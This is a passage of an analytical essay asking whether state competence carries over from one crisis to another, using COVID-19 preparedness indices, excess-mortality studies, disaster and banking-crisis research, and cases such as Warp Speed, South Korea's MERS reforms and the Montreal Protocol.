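Britain's record on protective equipment is a sharper comparison, because buying equipment and buying vaccines are both government purchasing. In the same year that the Vaccine Taskforce was securing vaccines, the government's purchasing of gowns, masks and other supplies left frontline workers without adequate protection and wasted billions of pounds, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). A forecaster who treated "emergency purchasing" as one domain would have expected much more similar results. Being a new organisation free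 of old habits doesn't explain the taskforce's success either, since Test and Trace was also new.

### Did the American success last?

Warp Speed was temporary by design. The government dropped the name in January 2021, and the agreement between the two departments was due to expire that May. Some of the knowledge stayed with the companies and with permanent agencies, including BARDA, the HHS office that funds the development of emergency medicines and vaccines.

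In August 2025 HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well enough against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money should go to other kinds of vaccine. Five years earlier, the same department had helped pay for Moderna's mRNA vaccine as part of its most successful pandemic programme.

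The decision does not show that the government had lost the ability to run something like Warp Speed. But its 2020 record had become a poorer guide for forecasting what it would actually do, even with vaccines. Capacity may also fade if companies move their staff and factories to other work.

### What the contrast can show

The American and British cases rule out the strongest version of the claim that competence is general, because excellent performance at one task did not guarantee even adequate performance at another under the same leaders and in the same emergency. The cases can't show how closely performance at different tasks is correlated, partly because people cite them for how much their results differ.

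Such contrasts are easy to find even under a one-factor model. If performance at any two tasks correlates at 0.8, and two tasks are chosen in advance, only about 20% of countries will be above average at one and below average at the other. But across ten tasks, about 54% of countries will be above average on at least one and below average on at least one other. With a correlation of 0.49, about 82% will. A pandemic response involves far more than ten tasks, so most countries could show a contrast like the one between vaccines and testing even if general competence mattered a great deal.

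The contrast also mixes up how well a country did relative to others with how hard each task was. Early testing may have been harder for most governments than buying vaccines, since they had only weeks to prepare and needed thousands of laboratory workers to do the job correctly. If the United States had ranked tenth in the world at both tasks, its results could still have been poor for testing and excellent for vaccines, because nearly every country did worse at testing. If every other country also kept the same rank, the rank correlation between the two tasks would be 1, despite the large difference in results.

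Britain's similar record fits the possibility that testing was the harder task, since that would affect both countries. If testing and vaccines drew on unrelated abilities, there would be no particular reason for both countries to succeed at vaccines and fail at testing. But two rich allies with strong pharmaceutical industries are not a random sample, and they may have shared the same strengths and gaps.

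## Did measures of general capacity predict how countries came through the pandemic?

Measures of general capacity probably did predict how countries fared worldwide, but too loosely to give a reliable forecast for any one country. In October 2019, the first edition of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranked almost every country by its readiness for an outbreak and put the United States first. Researchers who compared the scores with COVID-19 deaths in 2020 found more deaths in higher-scoring countries. Later studies adjusted for population age and unrecorded deaths, and most found that higher-scoring countries had done better. In the most detailed of these studies, general government effectiveness predicted death rates better than specific preparations for disease did.

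### What the index measures

The GHS Index is a preparedness index, which scores countries in advance on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Economist Impact, a research company, does the scoring using a framework it developed with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Researchers from all three organisations describe the method in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021). Analysts use public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions cover six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and public confidence in government.

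The index therefore combines measures specific to disease control, such as whether a country has rehearsed its outbreak plan, with measures of general capacity, such as how effective its government is overall. This makes the index useful for testing whether general competence matters in a crisis, as long as the parts are examined separately.

Britain came second in the 2019 ranking. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) points out that two years later the United States had the highest death toll in the world, more than 700,000, and Britain had about seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had called a "good outcome". Larger countries tend to have more deaths, but few people would have guessed from the ranking that these two would do so badly.

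Rose and colleagues reply that the index lists what a country could use in an emergency and does not forecast what its leaders will do. They compare it to a fire inspection, which can establish that the alarms work but not that people will leave the building when they ring. The 2019 edition also concluded that no country was sufficiently prepared, so ranking first did not mean that the United States was ready. This is a fair defence of the index, but predicting results also requires knowing how often countries use the capacities they have.

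### Why well-prepared countries seemed to do worse

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first tests in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*. They found a correlation of +0.31 between countries' index scores and their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. For the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the correlation was +0.37. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) also found that the index did not predict how members of the OECD, most of them rich countries, would respond.

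Part of the explanation is timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries and found that the correlation between index scores and COVID-19 deaths per head fell from +0.52 early in the pandemic to about zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. The scores had not changed over that period, but the virus had reached some well-prepared countries first, and the others had time to catch up. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022), a study of the first wave in 85 countries, also found that the disease was more severe where it arrived earlier, although the age of the population mattered far more.

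Age distorts the comparison because COVID-19 mostly kills old people, and countries with high index scores tend to have older populations. Those countries also count their dead more thoroughly. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9%. Governments that lacked the capacity to count deaths therefore appeared to have prevented more of them than they had.

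An invented example shows how these two errors can reverse a comparison. Suppose an old country records 90% of its COVID-19 deaths and a young one records 10%. Suppose also that, in a typical country, the disease kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Old country | Young country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 people | 162 | 13 |
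| Actual deaths per 100,000 | 180 | 132 |
| Deaths per 100,000 expected from its age structure | 240 | 88 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.5 |

On recorded deaths, the country with the older population seems to have done about 12 times worse than the younger one. Counting unrecorded deaths removes most of the gap, but the older country still does worse. Adjusting for age reverses the comparison, with the older country having 25% fewer deaths than expected and the younger country 50% more.

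The answer depends heavily on how many deaths went unrecorded, which can't be determined from poor records alone. If the young country had recorded 25% of its deaths instead of 10%, its actual death rate would be 53 per 100,000 and its ratio 0.6, better than the old country's.

### What changed after the corrections

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both missing records and age across 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. To allow for missing records, they used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) of excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected in normal times. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19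 at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at American rates.

Before the age correction, index scores had a correlation of +0.11 with excess mortality, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so the index accounted for about 15% of the variation between countries. Among countries with the same income per head, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, about an eighth of the world average of 1.79.

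The parts of the index varied greatly in how well they predicted the ratio. The last column of this table gives the chance that a country one standard deviation better than average on a given measure would still have a worse than average death rate. These figures are rough because they assume the scores are normally distributed.

| Measure | Correlation with the mortality ratio | Share of variation | Chance of a worse than average result |
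|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | 36% | 23% |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 | 35% | 23% |
| Overall index | −0.39 | 15% | 34% |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | 14% | 35% |
| Rapid response | −0.34 | 11% | 36% |
| Health system | −0.29 | 8% | 38% |
| Detection and reporting | −0.25 | 6% | 40% |
| Laboratory systems | −0.14 | 2% | 44% |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 | less than 1% | 49% |

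Laboratories and emergency operations did not predict deaths better than the overall quality of government did, as they should have if pandemic performance depended mainly on skills specific to disease control. This is evidence for a general factor. But a plan on paper is a poor measure of the ability to carry it out, so the specific capacities may have mattered more than these correlations suggest. There could also have been a halo effect, in which raters scored governments as more effective because their countries were rich.

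Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index they were testing. They did report that the relationship between the index and mortality disappeared when they replaced the IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. Only the risk environment still predicted lower mortality.

The three sets of estimates differ most for countries with low index scores, where the IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sets rely too much on reported deaths, and they cite a study of bodies in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right, but for almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, the IHME's figures come from a statistical model because nobody collected data on deaths. If the model is built on the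 assumption that more deaths are missed where institutions are weak, some of the correlation between weak institutions and high mortality comes from that assumption. The corrections give good reason to reject the early finding that preparedness made things worse, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

The GHS Index website nevertheless reported that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacities had lower mortality than less prepared ones. With a correlation of −0.39 and bell-shaped scores, about 63% of countries with above-average preparedness would have below-average mortality, which is more than the 50% expected by chance but not a vast majority.

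There was also a dispute about income, because rich countries score higher on the index and wealth may protect people in other ways, such as by paying for vaccines. Four researchers who had worked on a rival study raised this objection in a letter, *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2024). In Goldschmidt's 20 European countries, income was correlated with excess mortality about as strongly as the index was (−0.71 and −0.69). *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (2026), which covers mostly prosperous countries, found that age-adjusted excess mortality fell as income rose, though perhaps less steeply among the richest.

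### Islands

Boyd, Baker and Wilson suspected in *The Global Health Security Index* that islands had distorted earlier comparisons. Many small island states have weak health systems and low index scores, but they could keep the virus out by closing their borders. Including them with other countries would make preparedness look less useful than it was.

Their study, published in December 2025, separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions and used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced. After controlling for income and corruption, they found that a higher score predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality outside the islands. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher was associated with about 27 fewer. On islands, the index had no detectable relationship with mortality.

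The full statistical model accounted for 48% of the variation outside the islands, but part of that came from income and corruption. An earlier version of the analysis, with 49 islands and 145 other jurisdictions, gives a better idea of how well the index predicts alone. The correlation was −0.53 outside the islands, which corresponds to 28% of the variation, and −0.17 on the islands, which could easily be due to chance.

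Average excess mortality was 59 per 100,000 on islands and 193 elsewhere. According to the formula that Boyd and colleagues fitted to non-island countries, a country would need to score about 40 points higher on the index to lower its mortality from 193 to 59. The United States, the top scorer in the 2021 edition, was only about 31 points above the world average. So geography, or what it made possible, could matter more than the difference in measured preparedness between an average country and the best-prepared one.

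Being an island was not enough, however. Britain, which this study counts as an island, had a very high death toll. Governments also had to be willing to keep the virus out, and that willingness added little to a country's score on the index. Countries scored better on trade and travel if they had not restricted either because of disease, and Rose and colleagues found that countries with better scores on this item had more excess deaths in the first 100 days.

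New Zealand illustrates another reason why a country's results can differ from what its measured capacity would predict. According to press reports that Rose and colleagues cite, its government chose a strategy that avoided straining the weaknesses recorded in the index. A government that knows it can't trace thousands of infections has a strong reason to prevent them. Choices like this weaken the correlation between capacity and deaths, because they allow a country to succeed without being good at everything.

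Boyd and colleagues also tested whether the index predicted economic growth during the pandemic and found no robust evidence that it did. Even within a single crisis, a capacity that helped with one outcome did little to predict another.

### Trust and corruption

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, did the most to shift attention from preparedness to trust. It covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and separated death rates into how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died. Taiwan and Vietnam did well at preventing infections, but a high proportion of the people infected died. Georgia and Qatar had the opposite pattern.

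Bollyky and colleagues adjusted infection rates for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and income, and adjusted the proportion of infected people who died for age, body weight and other risks. They then compared the adjusted rates with each of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. None of the preparedness indices predicted either rate, nor did government effectiveness or state fragility.

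Countries where more people say that most others can be trusted tended to have lower infection rates. This measure of trust accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates (a correlation of about −0.41), and trust in government accounted for 7.4% (about −0.27). Countries with less corruption also tended to have fewer infections. Among middle-income and rich countries, more trust and less corruption went with higher vaccination rates, which suggests one way trust could save lives. But none of these measures predicted the share of infected people who died. The age of the population alone accounted for 47% of the variation in that share.

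If trust causes these differences, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. That is a big assumption, because countries where people trust one another also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and these or other factors may explain the differences. Some of the surveys also date from after the pandemic began, when a good response could already have raised trust. In a 2023 study, Ledesma and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.22) between trust in health advice and mortality, and it largely disappeared after they controlled for income.

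One team found government effectiveness to be the best single predictor and another found that it predicted nothing, although both used the IHME's estimates. They measured different outcomes, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how they handled income. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from infection rates and then compared what remained with each country's unadjusted score for government effectiveness. This understates the effect of anything closely tied to income. If government effectiveness has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income, as Hanson and Sigman's measure of state capacity does, the estimated effect will be only about 38% (1 − 0.79²) of what a comparison of equally rich countries would give. The effect of trust is probably understated less, because trust is less closely tied to income.

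No way of handling income is fully neutral. If a comparison ignores income, governments get credit for the advantages of wealth. But effective government also helps make countries rich, so adjusting fully for income removes some of the effect of competence.

The index's makers also found that corruption and social divisions mattered. Rose and colleagues compared *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths in 112 to 128 countries at four points, from 100 to 500 days after each country's first case. With other factors held constant, a country rated one point less corrupt on a 100-point scale of perceived corruption had 1.9 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people at 100 days and 3.7 fewer at 500 days. Social cohesion and being an island were also associated with fewer deaths at all four points. Experience of SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, helped at first, but its effect had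 almost vanished by 500 days.

These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. The model had about 20 explanatory variables for little more than 100 countries. The team chose the index's 12 indicators by repeatedly discarding the weakest until about two-thirds of the coefficients were statistically significant, which makes the remaining indicators look more reliable than they are. Some results are hard to believe. Countries with less political and security risk had more deaths in this model, as did those that had rehearsed their response plans. When several predictors measure nearly the same thing, a regression can overestimate one coefficient and offset the error by giving another the wrong sign.

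*The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that inequality makes pandemics longer and more severe. It also states that studies have found no link between preparedness and results, but this overlooks the studies that corrected for age. In the 2023 data, inequality had a correlation of only 0.17 with the mortality ratio, making it a weaker predictor than the index.

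### Forecasting one country

The estimate most favourable to general capacity is the correlation of 0.60 between effective government and low mortality. In a one-factor model, this correlation is the product of the two measures' loadings on general competence. If ratings of government effectiveness have a loading of about 0.81, as Hanson and Sigman's measure of bureaucratic quality does, then low mortality in the pandemic has a loading of about 0.60 / 0.81 = 0.74. This is between the loadings for tax revenue and law and order, which is surprisingly high for a new disease. But the figure relies on the IHME's estimates and is not adjusted for income, so it is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical value.

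Even at this upper limit, government effectiveness leaves 64% of the variation unexplained, and not all of that should be attributed to leaders' decisions. Bollyky and colleagues took account of season, altitude, income, density, earlier exposure to similar viruses and the two kinds of trust together, and still could not explain 61% of the variation in infection rates. Some of the remainder must be due to policy and luck, but some is error in the estimates, which range from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

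Government effectiveness would have been less useful for predicting death rates among rich countries. If, as assumed earlier, rich countries vary only half as much in general competence, the correlation falls from 0.60 to about 0.35. A rich country one standard deviation above the rich-country average in government effectiveness would then have about a 35% chance of a higher death rate than the average rich country.

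The United States shows how much the comparison group matters. Its mortality ratio must be close to 1, because Ledesma and colleagues used American death rates as the standard for every country. The world average was 1.79. Someone who used the index in 2019 to predict that the United States would do better than the world as a whole, given its age structure, would have been right on these estimates. But it would have been badly wrong to predict that the country would do better than other rich countries, since it came 41st of 57.

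The risk environment category would have given a more accurate forecast, because the United States ranked only 30th on it among the same 57 countries. Its high overall rank came from laboratories, plans and other specialised capacities. A forecaster who looked only at the general condition of American government and society would have expected a middling result for a rich country, which was closer to what happened. In 2019, however, nobody knew which of the six categories would matter most, and a forecaster had good reason to think that laboratories would be important in a pandemic.

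## Do societies that handle one crisis well handle the next one well?

To some extent they do. Countries with effective governments tend to lose fewer people to storms and floods as well as to disease, as we would expect if competence were partly general. But no study seems to have scored the same countries on several kinds of crisis and correlated the results. Performance can also change quickly within a single crisis. Some European countries went from having among the lowest COVID-19 death rates to among the highest within a year. Governments learn from disasters, but mostly they get better at handling the same kind.

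### Storms, floods and earthquakes

The economist Matthew Kahn published an influential study of this question in 2005, using data on disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had no fewer disasters than poor ones, but their disasters killed fewer people. Death tolls were also lower in democracies and in countries with better institutions.

It is difficult to compare how well societies handle crises because disasters differ in strength and location. Cevik and Jalles (2023) point out in *Corruption Kills* that a magnitude 7 earthquake killed more than 200,000 people in Haiti in 2010, while one of similar size caused only minor injuries in New Zealand. Better buildings explain much of the difference. But five months after that New Zealand earthquake, in February 2011, a weaker one much closer to the centre of Christchurch killed 185 people, although the country's institutions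 had hardly changed.

Tennant (2019), in *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality*, estimated how many people were exposed to strong winds and heavy rain in each of more than a thousand cyclones. After controlling for exposure, she found fewer deaths where the national government was more effective. She also found that deaths rose with local poverty within the Philippines, where every town has the same national government. In Cornell University's *Effective government saves lives in cyclones, other disasters* (2020), Tennant said that government effectiveness had played the same role in the pandemic. That is plausible, but her data covered only cyclones.

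*Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018. The researchers built a model from the floods up to 2014 and used it to predict deaths in 311 later ones, which gave an average of 93 deaths per flood. When they gave every country New Zealand's scores for democracy, quality of government and peace, the predicted average fell to 48. The later floods killed only about a tenth as many people on average as the earlier ones, so the relative fall is probably more reliable than either predicted average.

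Armed conflict was consistently the best political predictor of flood deaths, while the other political measures had modest effects on deaths in the typical flood. Like the findings on state capacity, this limits the study's use for forecasts about stable countries.

Cevik and Jalles estimated the link between corruption and disaster deaths separately for advanced economies. The estimate was 0.019, almost the same as the 0.021 for all countries, but it was less precise (a standard error of 0.014 instead of 0.008) and not statistically significant. The study therefore can't show whether corruption matters less in advanced economies.

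Their headline result, that the difference between the least and most corrupt countries implies a sixfold difference in disaster deaths per head, also calls for caution. But their outcome is the logarithm of deaths per head, and each extra point on a 0-to-6 corruption scale adds about 0.02 to it. On the usual reading, moving from one end of the scale to the other would raise deaths by only about 13%.

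### Banking crises

The evidence on banking is more mixed. Research in the 1990s found that banking crises were more likely in countries with weak law enforcement. But the 2008 crisis did some of its worst damage in Iceland, Ireland, Britain and the United States, which all scored well on governance, while no large bank failed in Canada or Australia. Iceland's three biggest banks collapsed within about a week. Twelve years later, Iceland had one of the lowest COVID-19 death rates in Europe, though being an island helped.

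In *"Long GFC"?*, Moreno Ibáñez, Ongena and colleagues (2022) compared the damage from the 2008 financial crisis with deaths per confirmed case in the first wave of COVID-19, across European countries, Spanish provinces and American states. In all three comparisons, places that had suffered more in the financial crisis had more deaths per case. A difference of two standard deviations in the severity of the financial crisis went with one to three more deaths per 100 cases, which is a large effect given that the average across countries was about 1.5.

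General incompetence could produce this pattern, but the study offers another explanation. The financial crisis left governments with less money, and in Spain and the United States the worst-hit areas had fewer hospital beds by 2018. One crisis would then have weakened the response to the next, even if the two required completely different skills. Deaths per recorded case is also an imperfect measure, because places that tested few people in March 2020 missed many mild cases, which raised their rates.

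### What a direct test would need

Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, came closest to comparing the same countries across different crises. They looked for the best predictors of excess mortality in 162 countries in 2020, averaging over many statistical models instead of choosing one. The rule of law was among the strongest predictors. In their simplest analysis, a country whose rule of law was one standard deviation stronger had about 0.24 fewer excess deaths per 1,000 people. They found no relationship between a country's past deaths from natural disasters and its excess mortality.

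This is only weak evidence against a general factor. Past disaster deaths depend heavily on geography. For example, Bangladesh has far more cyclones than Denmark. Brown and colleagues also controlled for the rule of law and income. If general competence reduces both disaster deaths and pandemic deaths, controlling for a good measure of competence would remove the correlation between the two.

A direct test would need a score for how well each country handled each kind of crisis, adjusted for severity. For floods and cyclones, researchers could compare deaths with the number of people exposed. For epidemics, they could use age-adjusted excess deaths, and for banking crises, lost output relative to the size of the initial shock. They would have to choose the events before looking at the results and include threats that never became disasters, because a threat that a government handles well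 may leave little trace. They would also need to compare rich countries with one another.

Even with such data, there may be too few countries to detect a correlation between how well they handle different kinds of crisis. Suppose that the abilities to handle floods and epidemics correlate at 0.5, but that luck accounts for 60% of the variance in each score. The scores will then correlate at only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, researchers would need about 194 countries, and the United Nations has 193 members. Averaging each country's scores over five floods would raise the expected correlation to 0.28 and cut the number of countries needed to about 100. Researchers can't do the same for pandemics, because COVID-19 is the only one of its scale in the past century.

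### From spring to autumn 2020

Czechia reacted quickly to the first wave of COVID-19. The government declared a state of emergency on 12 March 2020 and a week later became the first in Europe to make masks compulsory, according to *Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App by Czech Youth*. By October, the country had the highest rate of new infections in the European Union. *Do elections accelerate the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that in early September, a month before Senate elections, the 14-day infection rate was doubling about every ten days, but the government was reluctant to impose strict measures.

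*Impacts of COVID-19 pandemic through decomposition of life expectancy* reports that 129,289 people died in Czechia from all causes in 2020, 15% more than in 2019, and 139,891 in 2021, 25% more than in 2019. It also reports that life expectancy fell from 79.2 years to 77.3 over the same two years.

Several nearby countries had the same experience. According to *Comparing the COVID-19 pandemic in space and over time in Europe*, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia had very low death rates in the first wave. By late April 2021 each had more than 3,200 deaths per million people after adjusting for age and sex, the highest rates in Europe. *Risk of Depression, Anxiety, and Stress During the Second Wave of COVID-19* reports that Slovenia had one of Europe's most successful responses in spring 2020 but the highest death rate in the world that December.

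Goldschmidt found a similar reversal among 20 European countries. Of the five with the lowest death rates in July 2020, four (Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia) were among the five with the highest a year later. If the two rankings had been unrelated, the chance of at least four countries making that move would have been about 0.5%. The true probability is higher because infections spread easily between neighbouring countries, but the reversal was probably not just chance.

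The spring results may have been a poor measure of competence. These countries acted early, but they also had fewer travellers bringing in the virus, so their governments had an easier task. By autumn the virus was widespread, and governments had to trace many more infections and persuade a tired public to accept new restrictions. An easy spring may also have made people less afraid. Bulgaria had the lowest preparedness score of the 20 countries, so its later results were closer to what that score would have predicted.

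### Good containment and late vaccination

By the end of 2020, Japan, South Korea and Australia had each recorded fewer than 40 confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million people, while Britain and the United States had each recorded more than 1,000. But Britain and the United States vaccinated their populations faster. By the end of June 2021, nearly half of all people in those two countries were fully vaccinated, compared with about one in eight in Japan, one in ten in South Korea and fewer than one in ten in Australia.

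The reasons differed. Japan approved the Pfizer vaccine two months after the United States did because its regulators wanted a small trial in Japan first. Australia had ordered few Pfizer doses and was relying largely on the AstraZeneca vaccine until concerns about rare blood clots led officials to recommend Pfizer for younger adults. But all three governments had less reason to hurry than Britain or the United States because so few of their people were dying, and in March 2021 Australia's prime minister said that vaccination was not a race.

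Success at containing the virus may therefore have caused some of the delay. That would violate the one-factor model's assumption that performance in one domain does not directly affect performance in another. If success at one task makes a related task seem less urgent, the two results can be negatively correlated even among equally competent governments.

The delay was also temporary. By the end of 2021, Japan, South Korea and Australia had each fully vaccinated more than three-quarters of their people, compared with about 62% in the United States. A researcher scoring the vaccine programmes would have ranked the United States well ahead of all three in June but behind them in December.

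*National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries* found that countries with better governance scores started vaccinating earlier and had fewer excess deaths. The three late starters are exceptions to that pattern.

### What South Korea learned from MERS

South Korea responded poorly to Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). In May 2015 a man who had returned from the Middle East visited several clinics and hospitals over about ten days before anyone diagnosed him, according to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases*. He started a chain of infections that reached 186 people, as *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* describes, and 38 of them died.

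Testing was one of the weak points. The national disease-control agency did all the tests itself until 30 May, ten days after the first confirmed case. It then added 17 regional laboratories, followed by five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. Even so, the number of tests kept rising after the number of patients began to fall, a sign that capacity had been too low at the peak.

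*Biodefense and emergency use authorization* explains that a 2016 official review credited the end of the MERS outbreak to tracing and isolating people, since there was no vaccine or drug for the disease. This required fast diagnosis. After the outbreak, South Korea changed its rules to create an emergency procedure for approving tests, which it used in January 2020. By 4 February, health authorities had an approved COVID-19 test they could use, and within weeks the country could run more than 15,000 tests a day, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. The United States authorised the CDC's test on the same day, but most American laboratories could not use it for weeks.

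This is good evidence that a government can learn from a warning, but South Korea had also had earlier warnings. *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* argues that the country had also responded poorly to SARS in 2003 and swine flu in 2009. That judgment seems harsh for SARS, since South Korea had only three probable cases and no deaths. But if the response to SARS was good, the country's record in a single domain went from good to bad and back to good within 17 years.

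The reforms were also incomplete. In 2020, *COVID-19 in South Korea* reported that many experts still considered the country's preparations inadequate. The government had not built the planned infectious-disease hospitals, and the disease-control agency was still part of the health ministry.

Taiwan followed a similar path. In *The Long Shadow Of The Future*, Weber and Gilman describe a chaotic response to SARS in 2003, a new national command centre in 2004, and drills five years later that revealed poor communication between agencies. When they wrote their essay in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths and fewer than 450 cases.

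The lessons South Korea and Taiwan learned were closely tied to the diseases they had already faced. SARS and MERS had no vaccine, so governments learned to test, trace and isolate, but learned much less about buying vaccines quickly. South Korea was late to vaccinate against COVID-19, and Taiwan had given a first dose to only about 1% of its people when a serious outbreak began in May 2021.

There is even less sign that the learning spread to other kinds of emergency. In October 2022 a crowd crush in the Itaewon district of Seoul killed 159 people, though callors had begun warning the police more than three hours earlier. Learning from an earlier disaster had not spread to epidemics either. After the ferry Sewol sank in April 2014, killing 304 people, the government created a new ministry of public safety that November, but six months later South Korea mishandled MERS. These cases show that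 learning to manage one kind of emergency was not enough to prevent serious failures in others. They can't show how often learning spreads, because disasters that officials prevent attract little attention.

### Hurricanes and cyclones

FEMA's record has been uneven even with hurricanes. Many people criticised the agency for its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and it then improved under a new director. But it failed badly after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which killed an estimated 1,400 to 1,800 people. In 2006 Congress required FEMA's future heads to have experience in emergency management and made it easier for the agency to send help before a state asked for it. Most observers considered FEMA's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 much better.

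FEMA performed well after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but in 2017 it struggled to supply Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, which led to an estimated 2,975 deaths there. GAO found that more than half of the staff FEMA had deployed in October 2017 were not certified as qualified for the jobs they were doing. Maria was a harder test than Sandy because it struck an island within weeks of two other major hurricanes, but FEMA's performance in 2012 was still a poor guide to its performance in 2017.

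Some lessons of Katrina did spread to other kinds of emergency. Another law passed in 2006, partly in response to the hurricane, reorganised HHS's emergency preparations and created BARDA, which later helped fund the COVID-19 vaccines. Learning may spread more easily when a reform creates an organisation that can deal with several kinds of emergency. But the law did not prevent the CDC's failure with test kits.

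Bangladesh's improvement has been more lasting. A cyclone killed about 140,000 people there in 1991. After the country had expanded its warning system and built many more shelters, a powerful cyclone in 2007 killed about 3,400. Vesco and colleagues attribute the progress in Bangladesh and India to better preparation by more democratic and capable governments. But Bangladesh's progress on cyclones did not extend to enforcing its building rules. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, a day after large cracks had appeared in it.

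### Four international successes

People who doubt the pessimists' forecast for AI often point to problems that many countries solved together. These cases are evidence of how competent humanity is as a whole.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Chemical companies and their customers stood to lose money, and poorer countries stood to lose cheap refrigeration. But the largest producer, DuPont, could hope to sell substitutes, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch. Banning CFCs was harder than banning gain-of-function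 research would be, because an industry depended on them. It was easier than responding to a pandemic in that companies had years to change their products.

Before the year 2000, organisations spent an estimated $300 billion or more repairing computers that stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Few serious failures followed, but some countries that did much less work also had few problems, so it is unclear how much the repairs achieved. The technical work was enormous, but the politics were much easier than in a pandemic. The cost fell almost entirely on organisations that would themselves have suffered if their computers had failed. A company could fix its own computers without persuading anyone else to cooperate, and everyone knew the deadline.

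Nuclear non-proliferation was politically harder. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and several other governments abandoned their programmes. These governments gave up a weapon that could have protected them from invasion, so they had much more to lose than virus researchers would from a ban on their work. But the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they could offer allies protection or threaten to withdraw it. No great power had a similar interest in stopping gain-of-function research. The success was partial, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

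The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. They declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Armies gave up little, because gas had failed to break the stalemate of the First World War and was mainly useful against people without protection. Banning chemical weapons was probably about as hard politically as banning gain-of-function research, although destroying them safely took decades. The ban has not been fully effective, since Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013.

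People chose these four examples because they had turned out well, and pessimists chose the pandemic because it had not, so the five cases are not a representative sample. Laplace's rule, applied to four successes and one failure, would put the chance of success next time at 5/7, or 71%, but slow progress on climate change would be an obvious failure to add.

The successes show that humanity can solve some problems that are politically harder than banning gain-of-function research. They offer less evidence about emergencies such as a pandemic, because a government could be good at negotiating treaties and bad at responding to emergencies, or the reverse.

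### Are bans easy when nobody wants the thing?

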